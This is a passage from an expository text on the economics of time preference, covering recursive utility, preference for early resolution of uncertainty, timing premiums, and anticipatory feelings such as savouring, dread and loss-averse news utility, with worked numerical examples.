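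The objection is weaker for families because the son is a separate person. If his daughter's success makes his own life better, his mother has a reason to value that improvement as well as the success itself. Someone who thinks good news about a child adds nothing to a parent's welfare can still reject the extra weight.

### Whose well-being should guide advice?

The agent prefers the gamble at date 0 and the sure 50 at date 1, so an adviser who wants to help has to decide which date's preference to follow. Economists often avoid this choice by setting β to 1 when they judge what is best for a quasi-hyperbolic agent. The sure 50 is then worth 47.5 at date 0 and the gamble is worth 58.7, so the adviser recommends the gamble at both dates.

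Galperti and Strulovici give this practice a rationale. Suppose a planner adds up the agent's overall well-being at all dates, with weight α^t on date t. Welfare at date 1 then gets weight α through U_1 and αγ through U_0, for a total of α(1 + γ) = δ. By the same calculation, welfare at any date n gets weight δ^n, which is the criterion with β = 1.

The result depends on the choice of α^t. If a planner summed an agent's overall well-being across dates, weighting its overall well-being at date t by δ^t, and the agent maximised a discounted total, the weight on welfare at date n would be (1 + n)δ^n. A discounter with a linear anticipation term and a = 1 has the same weights, and they make the planner time-inconsistent even though the agent is time-consistent.

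Galperti and Strulovici also suggest that the agent's preference at date 0 may be a reasonable guide by itself, since it accounts for well-being at every later date. They argue that this kind of inconsistency follows from a wider concern for the future and isn't a sign of irrationality, which weakens the case for overruling people who show it. However, the agent at date 1 cares just as much about its future, and it wants the 50.

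The agent at date 1 leaves out its well-being at date 0. To keep to the plan, it would have to add U_0 to its evaluation with a weight of at least 0.87, nearly as much as it gives to its present well-being. Whether it should add U_0 depends on whether taking the 50 now can still make its earlier self worse off. It is easier to believe that what a son leaves his daughter can make his mother worse off, when she is still alive to see it, than that a choice now can make the agent worse off at a date that has passed.

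## Recursive utility and when uncertainty is resolved

An agent that adds the discounted expectation of tomorrow's value to today's welfare ends up with a discounted total, and it doesn't care when it learns a result that it can't act on. This changes if it uses a certainty equivalent instead of the expectation:

V_t = w_t + β CE_t[V_{t+1}], where CE_t[V] = φ⁻¹(E_t[φ(V)]).

V_t is the value of everything from date t on, and φ is an increasing function that describes the agent's attitude to risk in that value. If φ is linear, the formula reduces to the discounted total. If φ is concave, the agent is risk-averse and applies that aversion again at every date when it learns something.

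### Gambles as probability trees

A probability distribution over courses of welfare doesn't specify when the agent learns which course will occur. In 1978, David Kreps and Evan Porteus therefore modeled choices between probability trees, which they called "temporal lotteries". Each node of a tree gives consumption at one date and the probabilities of the nodes that can follow.

Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, draws two such trees. Both give consumption of 1 at date 0, 5 at date 1, and either 10 or 0 at date 2 with equal probability. One tree splits before date 1, so the agent knows at date 1 whether 10 or 0 is coming, while the other splits after date 1.

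The reduction of compound lotteries implies that the two trees are equally good, because they give the same chances of the same courses. Kreps and Porteus keep the other axioms of expected utility for the splits at any one date, but don't require an agent to merge splits at different dates.

### The same gamble at 60.7 and at 46

Suppose an agent doesn't discount and φ is the square root. It gets nothing at date 0, 21 for sure at date 1, and either 100 or 0 from gamble G at date 2. The expected total is 21 + 50 = 71, no matter when the agent sees the coin.

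If the agent sees the coin at date 1, V_1 is 121 or 21. The value at date 0 is

V_0 = (0.5 × √121 + 0.5 × √21)² ≈ 60.7.

If the agent doesn't see the coin until date 2, then at date 1 it still faces an even chance of 100 or 0, which it finds as good as a sure 25. So V_1 is 21 + 25 = 46. Since V_1 is certain, V_0 is also 46. The agent would give up to 14.7 units of welfare at date 0 to see the coin one date earlier, even though it can't act on the news.

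The difference comes from whether the agent adds the 21 before or after it applies the square root. With early news, it adds the 21 to each possible payoff first, and the square root curve is fairly straight between 21 and 121. With late news, it applies the square root to 0 and 100 and adds the 21 afterwards, and the curve bends much more between 0 and 100. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total always adds the 21 first, so it values the gamble at 60.7 either way.

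Ai, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *An Arrow-Pratt Theory of Preference for Early Resolution of Uncertainty*, turn this into a general test. Let e = φ(V_2), and let

f(e) = φ(w_1 + βφ⁻¹(e)).

We can compare the two trees by comparing E[f(e)], for early news, with f(E[e]), for late news. The average of a convex function is at least as high as the function of the average, so the agent prefers early news if f is convex and late news if f is concave. In the example, f(e) = √(21 + e²), which is convex.

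In terms of φ, the agent never prefers late news if

βA(βx + y) ≤ A(x) for all positive x and y,

where A = −φ″/φ′ measures aversion to risk at a given level of value. Stanca credits this condition to Tomasz Strzalecki. Without discounting, it means that the agent must not become more averse to a fixed risk as its level of value rises. The square root passes the test because A(x) = 1/(2x).

Other agents prefer late news. For example, an agent with φ(x) = x² likes risk and values the gamble at 86.8 with early news and 91.7 with late news. Without the sure 21, the square-root agent would value G at 25 whether the news came early or late, because there would be nothing to add before or after taking the root.

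### When early news comes with a shared risk

A gamble can reveal future payoffs early if payoffs at different dates are correlated. Gamble A gives (100, 100) or (0, 0) at dates 1 and 2, while gamble C gives 100 or 0 at each date, decided by a separate coin toss. The agent knows both payoffs at date 1 under A, but has to wait for the second toss under C. However, under C, a payoff of 100 at one date can make up for a payoff of 0 at the other.

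The square-root agent values A at 50. For C, V_1 is 125 or 25, so V_0 is about 65.5. If the agent could see both of C's coins at date 1, it would value C at 72.9. Waiting therefore lowers C's value by 7.4, but the agent still prefers C to A.

Stanca asks when the preference for spreading risk outweighs the preference for news in this way. He considers functions φ for which the agent prefers early news at every discount factor. All agents with such a φ dislike correlation of this kind exactly when φ is concave and relative risk aversion, xA(x), never falls as x rises. When φ is the square root, xA(x) is always one half. The condition limits how quickly aversion to a fixed risk can fall as value rises, and therefore how much the agent would give up for news it can't use.

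### Separating risk from the spread of consumption over time

The best-known recursive model is one that Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published in 1989. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, use a formula equivalent to

U_t = [(1 − β)c_t^ρ + βM_t^ρ]^(1/ρ), with M_t = (E_t[U_{t+1}^α])^(1/α),

where c_t is consumption, M_t is the certainty equivalent of value at the next date, and ρ and α are below 1 and not zero. U_t is measured in units of consumption, so a constant c for ever has U = c.

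Two special cases show what α and ρ do. If nothing is uncertain, the expectation has no effect, so the ranking of consumption paths depends only on ρ and β, not on α. If a coin toss sets consumption at a constant level forever and the agent sees the result at once, the gamble is worth [E(c^α)]^(1/α), which does not depend on ρ.

Economists describe the first attitude by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how readily a person shifts consumption between dates. With an EIS of 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in the return on saving raises the ratio of later to earlier consumption by about 1.5 per cent. They describe the second by relative risk aversion (RRA), 1 − α.

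In the usual additive model, an agent maximises the expected discounted sum of c^ρ/ρ. This is the case α = ρ, so RRA must equal 1/EIS. A person with an EIS of 1.5 then has an RRA of two thirds, and is indifferent between consuming 72 forever for certain and an even chance of consuming 100 or 50 forever. In the Epstein–Zin model, we can keep the EIS at 1.5 and raise the RRA to 10, which lowers the certainty equivalent from 72 to 54 without changing how the person ranks consumption paths that are certain.

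The separation is not free. We can split risk aversion into two parts,

RRA = 1 − α = (1 − ρ) + (ρ − α).

The first part, 1/EIS, would remain in the additive model. The second is the extra aversion to risk that Epstein and Zin allowed, and the agent prefers early news if and only if this extra aversion is positive. So choosing an EIS and an RRA also fixes the attitude to timing. The square-root agent belongs to this family if welfare is c^ρ/ρ, ρ is positive and α is half of ρ.

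### Exponential risk aversion

Timing stops mattering if adding a sure amount to a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by that amount. Exponential functions have this property. Let φ(x) = −e^(−kx), where k is positive, and suppose the agent doesn't discount. Then

e^(−kV_0) = e^(−kw_0) E_0[e^(−kV_1)].

Substituting the same formula for V_1, V_2 and so on gives

e^(−kV_0) = E_0[e^(−k(w_0 + w_1 + w_2 + …))].

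The agent therefore maximises the expected exponential utility of its total welfare. With k = 0.02, G alone is as good as a sure 28.3, and 21 followed by G is as good as a sure total of 49.3, whether the agent sees how the coin lands early or late.

Discounting brings the timing preference back. With β = 0.9, the gamble is worth 43.2 at date 0 with early news and 41.8 with late news. With early news, the agent discounts the 100 to 90 before judging the risk, whereas with late news it judges the full risk of 100 or 0 and then discounts the result. Reducing a gamble's spread by a tenth reduces the amount its risk takes off its value by more than a tenth, so the agent prefers early news. In terms of the general condition, A is always k, and βk is less than k.

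The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent interpret the exponential formula as expressing caution about probabilities that might be wrong. On this reading, the agent calculates the expected payoff for every possible probability of winning G, adds a penalty that grows with the probability's distance from 50 per cent, and values G at the lowest total. With k = 0.02, the total is lowest at a 12 per cent chance of winning, where the expected payoff of 11.9 and the penalty of 16.4 add up to 28.3. Stanca extends this reading to other functions φ, including those of the Epstein–Zin model, under a slightly stronger version of his condition on relative risk aversion.

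### Choosing an option that is worse whatever happens

The square-root agent can prefer an option that is worse by its own standards on every outcome of the coin. Suppose it sees the coin at date 1 and chooses between

- 21 at date 0, followed by 100 or 0 at date 1
- nothing at date 0, followed by 120 or 20 at date 1.

If the coin lands heads, the first option gives a total of 121 and the second gives 120. If it lands tails, the totals are 21 and 20. The agent ranks sure courses by their total, so it would choose the first option if it knew how the coin would land. But it values the first option at 21 + 25 = 46 and the second at 59.5, so it chooses the second.

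A preference is monotone if it never does this. In *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) identify all the recursive and monotone preferences over infinite-horizon temporal lotteries. The class includes the exponential model, which economists call "risk-sensitive". It also includes Uzawa–Epstein preferences, under which the agent takes plain expectations but has a discount factor that varies with consumption. Several models proposed by Epstein and Zin and by Philippe Weil are not in the class.

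The exponential model is monotone because the agent treats a sure 21 the same way whether it arrives before the gamble or as part of it. The model remains monotone with discounting, even though the agent then prefers to learn the outcome early.

Monotonicity also makes the effect of risk aversion easier to predict. In *Risk Aversion and Precautionary Savings in Dynamic Settings*, Bommier and Le Grand (2019) prove that when income is uncertain and interest rates are known, greater risk aversion always raises saving among people with monotone recursive preferences.

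A defender of the square-root agent can reply that the two options differ in more than their totals. With the first, the agent at date 0 faces a date that may be empty, while the second guarantees at least 20. But this agent doesn't mind an empty date under certainty, since it finds (21, 0) as good as (0, 21). It would have to explain why the date of a payment matters only when the agent doesn't know the rest of the course.

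### The past and the calendar

The recursive agent can forget its past welfare, but an agent that maximises the expected square root of its total has to remember it.

In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) works out how much such an agent needs to remember. In a Markov decision process, the present state and action determine the chances of the next state. If preferences depend on the past, however, the agent may need its whole history to evaluate a plan. Haskell groups two histories together if they lead to the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every common future plan, and they remain equivalent after any common next step. He proves that these groups are the smallest memory that, together with the physical state, allows a recursive calculation.

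For the agent that takes the square root of its total, the groups are the possible running totals. After ten dates, each with welfare of 100 or 0, there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible totals. An agent that keeps track of its running total can evaluate its options one date at a time and still be indifferent to early news. So recursion alone doesn't produce the preference for early news. The agent must also judge each gamble without regard to welfare it has already received.

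An agent with an exponential utility function doesn't need to remember past welfare, but if it discounts, it may need to know the date. Suppose it maximises the expected exponential utility of its discounted total welfare, with k = 0.02 and β = 0.9. On date 0, it values an immediate even chance of 100 or 0 at 28.3. On date 10, the same amounts count for only 35 per cent as much in the discounted total, so the agent is less averse to the risk and values the gamble at 41.5. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026) point out in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming* that the best policies under such a criterion are very often non-stationary, meaning that the best action in a given state changes with the date.

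The recursive exponential agent applies the same k at every date, so it values the immediate gamble at 28.3 on date 10 too. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak study an agent that combines this certainty equivalent with the time attitude of the Epstein–Zin model. The value v(s) of being in state s satisfies a Bellman equation,

v(s) = max_a [(1 − β)u(s, a)^p + βM(s, a)^p]^(1/p),

where u(s, a) is present utility from action a, p plays the part of ρ, and M(s, a) is the exponential certainty equivalent of v in the next state.

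If there were a last date, the agent could solve this equation by working backwards from it. Without one, v appears on both sides, and there might be no solution or several. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that there is exactly one solution if present utility stays between two positive bounds and some mild continuity conditions hold. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value in this equation then follows an optimal policy, and it can ignore both its past and the date.

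### Three properties that conflict

Economists would like a model in which the agent keeps to its plans, doesn't care about the timing of news that it can't use, and has an attitude to risk that we can set independently of its attitude to time. According to *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2019), no existing model has all three properties in general. The additive model doesn't separate attitudes to risk and time. In Kreps–Porteus models, the agent cares about the timing of news even when it can't use it, unless the model reduces to expected utility.

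A third model, from an unpublished 1978 paper by Selden and Stux, gives up consistency over time. In this "dynamic ordinal certainty equivalent" (DOCE) model, the agent replaces the uncertain consumption at each date with its certainty equivalent, as seen from today, and then values the resulting stream of certain consumption. The utility functions for risk and for time can be chosen separately. When the agent learns the outcome has no effect on the value, because it doesn't change the probabilities of consumption at each date.

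An example with welfare in place of consumption shows why the agent breaks its plans. Suppose the agent uses a square-root utility function to find the certainty equivalent of welfare at each date, then adds these without discounting. A coin lands at date 1. Heads gives 100 units of welfare at date 1 and none at date 2. After tails, the agent can choose 30 units at date 1 or 40 at date 2.

If the agent plans at date 0 to take the 30 when the coin lands tails, date 1 is an even chance of 100 or 30, which is worth 59.9. If it plans to take the 40, date 1 is an even chance of 100 or 0, worth 25, and date 2 is worth 10, for a total of 35. So the agent plans to take the 30. But if the coin does land tails, no uncertainty remains, and the agent takes the 40. The recursive square-root agent plans to take the 40 from the start, because it first values each branch as it will be at date 1.

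Despite this conflict, the undiscounted exponential agent comes close to having all three properties. It keeps to its plans and is indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved, and we can change k without changing how it ranks sure courses. But its attitude to risk must have the exponential form, so the separation is only partial. The agent also can't discount future welfare.

Kubler and colleagues recover all three properties by restricting the choices the agent faces, not just its preferences. Their agent divides its wealth between consumption and saving, and its savings between safe and risky assets. In this setting, two conditions are sufficient for the properties to hold.

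- The curves for time and for risk are both power functions or logarithms, so that doubling every amount never changes a ranking.
- The best portfolio has the same certainty-equivalent return in every state at a given date, although this return can change from one date to the next.

The second condition holds if returns are independent over time. After a good year, the agent is then richer but has learned nothing about future returns. It faces the same problem on a larger scale, so it has no reason to revise its plan. Under these conditions, a DOCE agent and a Kreps–Porteus agent with the same two curves make identical choices. If both curves are exponential, it is enough that there is a safe asset whose future returns are known in advance.

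These conditions offer only a limited way around the problem, because they work partly by excluding the trees on which the two models disagree. With three dates, for example, an agent in this setting never faces a choice in which date-1 consumption is the same in every outcome but the agent learns early whether the future will be good or bad.

When returns are correlated over time, how much the two models' choices differ depends on the EIS. In simulations by Kubler and colleagues, the choices are similar for an EIS between about 0.2 and 0.4, a range supported by many studies of behaviour without risk. They can differ widely at 1.5 to 2, the values common in finance. In one case with an EIS of 2.5 and an RRA of 6, the Kreps–Porteus investor holds about 15 times as much of the safe asset as of the risky one. The ratio is only 4.4 for a DOCE investor who foresees their own changes of plan.

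### How much is early news worth?

The high values of the EIS come from attempts to explain the stock market. Shares have returned far more than safe assets, and an additive model can account for the gap only if people are implausibly averse to risk. In 2004, Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron proposed that expected growth in consumption changes slowly, so a small shock this month affects consumption for years. With Epstein–Zin preferences, an EIS of 1.5 and an RRA of 7.5 or 10, their model fits many facts about asset prices.

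Epstein and colleagues ask what else these numbers imply. Suppose you face consumption of this kind for ever, and someone offers to tell you next month how all of it will turn out, though you can't use the information to change anything. Their "timing premium" is the largest fraction of your consumption, now and at every later date, that you would give up for this information. By this measure, the square-root agent would give up 24 per cent of its welfare to see G's coin at date 1, since 46 is 24 per cent less than 60.7.

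| Model of consumption | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly changing growth, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Slowly changing growth, changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent growth each month | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 6.8% or 9.5% |
| Rare disasters, constant risk | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters, persistent changes in risk | 3 | 1 | 42% |

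In the first two models, the person would give up 48 to 57 per cent of consumption to remove the risk completely. Learning the outcome sooner is worth about half as much.

When the EIS is 1 and volatility is constant, Epstein and colleagues find an exact formula, which we can write as

premium = 1 − exp[−½(RRA − 1) × β²σ²/(1 − β²) × (1 + m)].

Here σ measures the monthly variability of consumption growth, and m measures how much slow changes in expected growth add to long-run risk. With Bansal and Yaron's values, m is about 3.7 and an RRA of 10 gives a premium of 27 per cent. Setting m to 0 lowers the premium to about 7 per cent. Persistent changes in expected growth raise the premium because news about next month's growth is also news about growth in many later years.

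Epstein and colleagues find premiums of 20 to 40 per cent implausible. They admit this is a subjective judgement and that they know of no market or experimental evidence on how much people would pay. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) also study whether people would pay to learn their lifetime consumption now.

One could make the premium small by choosing an EIS close to 1/RRA. But with an RRA high enough to explain share prices, the EIS would have to be far below 1, and Bansal and Yaron's model would then predict interest rates that are too high or too variable. Changing the attitude to risk can increase the premium. If people weigh disappointing results more heavily, to a degree that matches their aversion to one month's risk in the Epstein–Zin model, the premium roughly doubles when growth is independent.

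Stanca accepts the criticism and finds that the same parameters also imply people would pay an unreasonably large amount to remove persistence from consumption growth. He proposes a more flexible φ that partly separates risk aversion from the preference for early news. It can produce as much aversion to correlation as the standard model with lower, more realistic risk aversion.

Ai and colleagues, who include Bansal and Yaron, offer a way to measure the preference without assuming the whole utility function. For small risks, they show that

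gain from early news ≈ ½ × η × variance of V_1,

where the variance is that of V_1 once the agent has heard the news, and η measures how strongly the agent prefers early news. For the square-root agent with 21 and then G, η is about 0.009 and the variance is 2,500, so the formula gives a gain of 11.4. The true gain is 14.7, and the error arises because G is a large risk. They estimate η from share returns around economic announcements. This could replace an assumption about curves with evidence, but it still infers a taste for news from prices that depend on much else.

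A modeller can also accept the premium as a side effect. Epstein has always regarded it as a drawback of separating attitudes to risk and time. A modeller who needs that separation may be willing to accept a small premium, but judging by the numbers, the premium is often large.

Kreps and Porteus suggested that early news might help with planning that the model leaves out. Epstein and colleagues reply that the news concerns consumption itself, not income, so anyone who accepts this explanation has to say what the person could plan differently. Relief from anxiety seems a more natural reason to pay for early news, but it can't be a recursive agent's reason. Anxiety matters more the longer a person has to endure it, so the person's willingness to accept a given risk would change as the date of the result approached. Recursive utility rules out this form of time inconsistency.

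## Hope, dread and news as present welfare

An agent that feels anxious while it waits has a reason that a recursive agent lacks for wanting early news. Its beliefs affect how it feels while it holds them, so they raise or lower its felt welfare on those days.

### Kisses, shocks and hamster cages

In his survey about kisses and electric shocks, Loewenstein asked the 30 students about each event at six delays, from zero to ten years, and told them to treat every event as certain. The table gives the average amount they would pay at each delay, as a multiple of the amount for an immediate event.

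| Delay | 3 hours | 24 hours | 3 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the kiss | 1.30 | 1.59 | 1.78 | 1.31 | 0.64 |
| Avoiding the shock | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 1.84 |

The students would pay about as much to avoid a shock now as to avoid one in three days, and dread appears only at longer delays. The best delay for the kiss is uncertain, because the figure for three days has a standard error of about 0.49.

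In another survey, Loewenstein asked people for the smallest immediate payment they would accept to clean hamster cages for three hours. On average they wanted $30 to do the job within a week and $37 to do it in a year, and only 2 of the 37 respondents asked for less when the job was a year away. The payment was immediate in both cases, so interest rates can't explain the difference, though some people may have expected to be busier in a year.

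Loewenstein's model predicts that people will put off brief pleasures more readily than lasting ones. Delaying a brief pleasure by a day is worthwhile if the extra day of savouring adds more value than a day's discounting removes. Delaying a permanent improvement by a day means a day without it, so savouring has to be much stronger to compensate. For the same reason, people get a brief pain over with but, as Loewenstein notes, always put off losing a leg.

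### Expected utility over states of mind

Loewenstein's model covers only events that are certain. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extends expected utility to agents that have feelings about a gamble before they learn the result. An outcome then includes the agent's state of mind during the wait as well as what it finally gets. The agent assigns a utility to each combination and maximises expected utility.

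Suppose an agent is risk-neutral in its payoff, but each date of waiting for an uncertain payoff causes anxiety that lowers its welfare by a tenth of the payoff's standard deviation. Gamble G, which pays 100 or nothing with equal chances, has an expected payoff of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. One date of waiting therefore lowers the agent's welfare by 5, and the agent finds G as good as a sure 45.

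Caplin and Leahy use a portfolio example to show how anticipation could affect asset prices. If G were a share and every investor felt the anxiety just described, the share would cost as much as a safe asset that pays 45. Its average return would be 11 per cent higher than the safe asset's, since 50/45 ≈ 1.11. With two dates of waiting, the difference would be 25 per cent. But these investors would show no aversion to risk if an experimenter offered them coin tosses that settle at once.

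Caplin and Leahy also show that anticipatory feelings can make an agent time-inconsistent. Suppose the anxious agent can exchange G for a sure 47 just before the coin lands. At date 0, it wants to plan on the exchange, because a sure 47 without anxiety is better than an expected 50 with 5 of anxiety. But by the time it can make the exchange, the anxiety is past, so it keeps G, which has the higher expected payoff. If it foresees this, it will be anxious the whole time, so it would give up as much as 2 units of welfare to commit itself to the exchange.

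In Bushong's example, a holiday package is worth well over its $10,000 price if the buyer counts the months of looking forward to it, but far less otherwise. If she can cancel up to 24 hours before departure and lose only $50, she will cancel, because by then she has already had the anticipation. A buyer who foresees this can't look forward to the holiday, so she doesn't book it. If the contract allows no refunds, she books and goes, and is better off. A time-consistent agent would gain nothing by losing the right to a refund.

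### Averaging payoffs before or after the feeling

Suppose an agent waits for G's payoff at date 1, and the function h determines how strongly it feels about what it expects. There are two easily confused ways to write its anticipation:

- h(E_1[w_2]), the feeling produced by the average payoff it expects
- E_1[h(w_2)], the average of the feelings that each possible payoff would produce.

Only h(E_1[w_2]) makes the timing of news matter. By the law of iterated expectations, the date-0 expectation of E_1[h(w_2)] is E_0[h(w_2)], whatever the agent learns at date 1. With E_1[h(w_2)] and h as the square root, the agent maximises the expectation of w_2 + √w_2. This is 50 + 5 = 55 for G, the same as for a sure 48.1, since 48.1 + √48.1 ≈ 55.

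An agent that feels √E_1[w_2] also averages 5 if it sees the coin at date 1, but gets √50 ≈ 7.07 if the coin stays hidden until date 2.

| When the agent sees the coin | Expected payoff | Average anticipation | Value of G | Sure payoff as good as G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 1 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 48.1 |
| Date 2 | 50 | 7.07 | 57.07 | 50 |

The agent looks risk-neutral when news comes late and slightly risk-averse when it comes early, although it feels the same way about prospects in both cases. The gap is proportionally larger for long shots. With late news, a 1 per cent chance of 100 is as good as a sure 1, but with early news it is only as good as a sure 0.44, so the agent has a good reason not to check a lottery ticket.

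It may even turn down news that it could use. Suppose it can salvage a payoff of 2 if it sees the coin land badly at date 1. Early news then gives 0.5 × (100 + 10) + 0.5 × (2 + √2) ≈ 56.7, which is less than the 57.07 it gets by waiting. If it could salvage 3, it would prefer the early news.

The agent prefers late news because the square root is concave. With a convex function such as h(x) = x²/100, the average anticipation is 25 with late news and 50 with early news. The total value of G is then 75 with late news, the same as a sure 50, and 100 with early news, the same as a sure 61.8. An agent with this h therefore prefers to see the coin early. If h is a straight line, as in the linear anticipation term, the timing of news makes no difference.

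### Welfare from changes in expectations

A prospect might affect the agent only when it changes. Bushong describes someone who thinks she probably won't have time for a holiday, then learns that she probably will, and then has it confirmed. If she savours prospects, she feels better every day from the first good news until the holiday. If she reacts only to news, she feels a large boost when the holiday becomes likely, a smaller one when it is confirmed, and nothing in between.

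Kőszegi and Rabin (2009), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, model welfare at each date as coming partly from consumption and partly from changes in beliefs about present and future consumption. They point out that if a person carries out plans she always held, consumption on a given date produces no welfare from news on earlier dates. The model therefore doesn't count a good again for each day she waits for it, unless her beliefs keep changing.

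Suppose first that news is all that matters, and that good and bad news count equally. Let W be total welfare over dates 1 to T. The news at date t is E_t[W] − E_{t−1}[W], the change in the expected total since the previous date. Adding up the news gives

(E_1[W] − E_0[W]) + (E_2[W] − E_1[W]) + … + (E_T[W] − E_{T−1}[W]) = W − E_0[W].

The intermediate expectations cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. At date T nothing is uncertain, so E_T[W] is W. The news therefore adds up to the actual total minus the total the agent expected at the start.

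The agent's preferences depend on whether its choice affects its initial expectation. If it expected 30 before it knew its options, then G brings 50 − 30 = 20 of news on average and a sure 60 brings 60 − 30 = 30. The same 30 is subtracted from every option, so the agent ranks gambles by their expected total. But if the agent forms its expectation after choosing, G brings 50 − 50 = 0 on average and a sure 60 brings 60 − 60 = 0. The same is true of every gamble, so the agent is indifferent between them all, including a sure 60 and a sure −60.

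The indifference disappears if welfare itself also counts. Suppose the agent maximises the expectation of W plus η times the news, where η is positive. If the initial expectation is fixed, the agent maximises (1 + η)E[W] minus a constant. If the expectation adjusts to the choice, it maximises E[W]. In both cases the agent ranks gambles by E[W], so linear news doesn't affect its choices between them.

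The cancelling works only if news about distant dates counts as much as news about today. Kőszegi and Rabin think it more plausible that it counts for less. Suppose an agent expects to consume 50 at each of dates 1 and 2, and at date 1 feels news about date 2 only half as strongly. If it unexpectedly moves 10 from date 2 to date 1, it gets 10 of good news and only 5 of bad news. At date 2 it feels no further loss, because by then it expects 40. Such an agent can't stick to an even split unless extra consumption becomes less valuable as consumption grows, so it may consume too much early on.

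### When bad news hurts more

In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, bad news lowers welfare more than equally good news raises it. Suppose bad news counts double and the agent already expects to play G. If the agent learns everything at once, its expected payoff rises or falls by 50 with equal probability, so its average welfare from news is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −25. If it instead gets a hint at date 1 that is right 75 per cent of the time, its expected payoff moves to 75 or 25, then moves again at date 2. The table shows the average welfare from news in each case.

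| What the agent learns about G | All news counts fully | News before date 2 counts half |
|---|---|---|
| The result at date 1 | −25 | −12.5 |
| The result at date 2 | −25 | −25 |
| A hint that is 75% accurate, then the result | −31.25 | −25 |
| A hint that is 60% accurate, then the result | −29 | −26.5 |

Hints are harmful because they can be wrong. The agent may become hopeful after a good hint and then be disappointed, and the disappointment outweighs the earlier pleasure. If early news is felt less strongly, the agent prefers to learn the whole result early. But Kőszegi and Rabin prove that a sufficiently weak hint makes the agent worse off, no matter how little early news counts. A weak hint moves the agent's expectation slightly, which causes some pain on average, but it barely reduces the later surprise.

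Loss aversion also makes the agent's attitude to risk depend on what it expected. Suppose the agent chooses between G and a sure payoff just before the coin lands. It gets welfare from both payoffs and news, and feels bad news twice as strongly as good news. Kőszegi and Rabin compare the worst results the agent used to expect with the worst it expects now, and so on up to the best. If a sure 50 replaces an even chance of 0 or 100, the worse half of the results rises from 0 to 50, which is good news, and the better half falls from 100 to 50, which is bad news.

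| What the agent expected before choosing | Sure payoff as good as G |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| A sure 50 | 41.7 |
| G | 50 |
| Whatever it commits itself to now | 25 |

An agent that expected a payoff of 0 can't be disappointed, so it is neutral towards risk. If it expected a sure 50, G gives it either 100 plus 50 for good news or 0 minus 100 for bad news, which counts double. The average is 25. A sure 41.7 also gives 25, because the shortfall of 8.3 subtracts 16.7. If the agent can commit in advance, a sure payoff brings no news, but the news from G still lowers its welfare by 25 on average.

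Without commitment, the agent can expect only what it will choose. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that it picks the best plan that it would carry out. Suppose the alternative to G is a sure 30. The agent would prefer to expect the 30 and take it, since G is worth only 25 when expected. But once it expected 30, it would find G worth 55, because winning would be good news, and it would switch. It therefore has to expect G. The agent would keep to a plan to take a sure payoff only if the payoff were at least 40. In their web appendix, Kőszegi and Rabin drop the assumption that a person starts with correct expectations, because nobody has had correct beliefs about every future event since birth.

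### Choosing to be optimistic

If anticipating good prospects is pleasant, an agent could gain by exaggerating them. In *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), people hold the beliefs that give them the highest average welfare over time, allowing for the bad decisions that false beliefs cause. A slight bias towards optimism almost always raises average welfare, because a small departure from the best decision reduces welfare very little.

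Suppose an agent decides at date 1 how many hours to work at date 2. Each hour will add 10 units of welfare, but the effort of working s hours subtracts s²/2. The best choice is 10 hours, which gives 100 − 50 = 50 units. At date 1, the agent also gets welfare from anticipation, equal to a fifth of the welfare it expects at date 2. If it believes that an hour adds more than 10 units, it enjoys more anticipation but works more than 10 hours, which lowers its welfare at date 2.

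| Believed return per hour | Hours worked | Anticipation | Actual welfare at date 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 11 | 11 | 12.1 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 15.6 | 46.9 | 62.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 60 |

Believing that the return will be 11 adds 2.1 to welfare through anticipation and subtracts only 0.5 through wasted effort. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the net gain peaks at a believed return of 12.5. At 15, the gain and loss cancel, and the optimist does no better than a realist.

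Brunnermeier and Parker find that investors with such beliefs overestimate their returns and like assets with a small chance of a very large gain. They also predict that people who save out of an uncertain income will be overconfident and overly optimistic.

If no decision depends on the belief, an agent that feels hope and dread while waiting for G would do best to be certain of winning. An agent that cares about news should instead start out certain of losing, because news adds up to W − E_0[W], which is highest when the initial expectation is lowest.

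Bushong raises a deeper problem, which is that people who can believe anything can choose beliefs that feel good and also lead to the right decisions. For instance, a person could believe in a wonderful afterlife for anyone who makes the most of their actual life. The trade-off in the table exists only because the agent can't separate its hopes from its decisions in this way. A theory of chosen beliefs therefore needs an account of which beliefs people can talk themselves into, because its predictions depend on that.

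### Levels of belief, changes in belief and recursive values

Dillenberger and Raymond (2019), in *Additive-Belief-Based Preferences*, put savouring, anxiety and news into one framework. They consider gambles with a single date of news before the result, and assume that the agent's beliefs change only in response to evidence. The agent's value is the expectation of three added terms,

V = E[u(outcome) + ν_1(initial belief, belief after the news) + ν_2(belief after the news, outcome)].

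In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, ν_1 and ν_2 measure gains and losses as beliefs change. In Caplin and Leahy's model, ν_1 depends only on the belief the agent holds after the news, as the square-root agent's feelings about G did. Feelings that depend on the belief at the end of date 1 can also be written as depending on the belief at the start of date 2, because the belief is the same.

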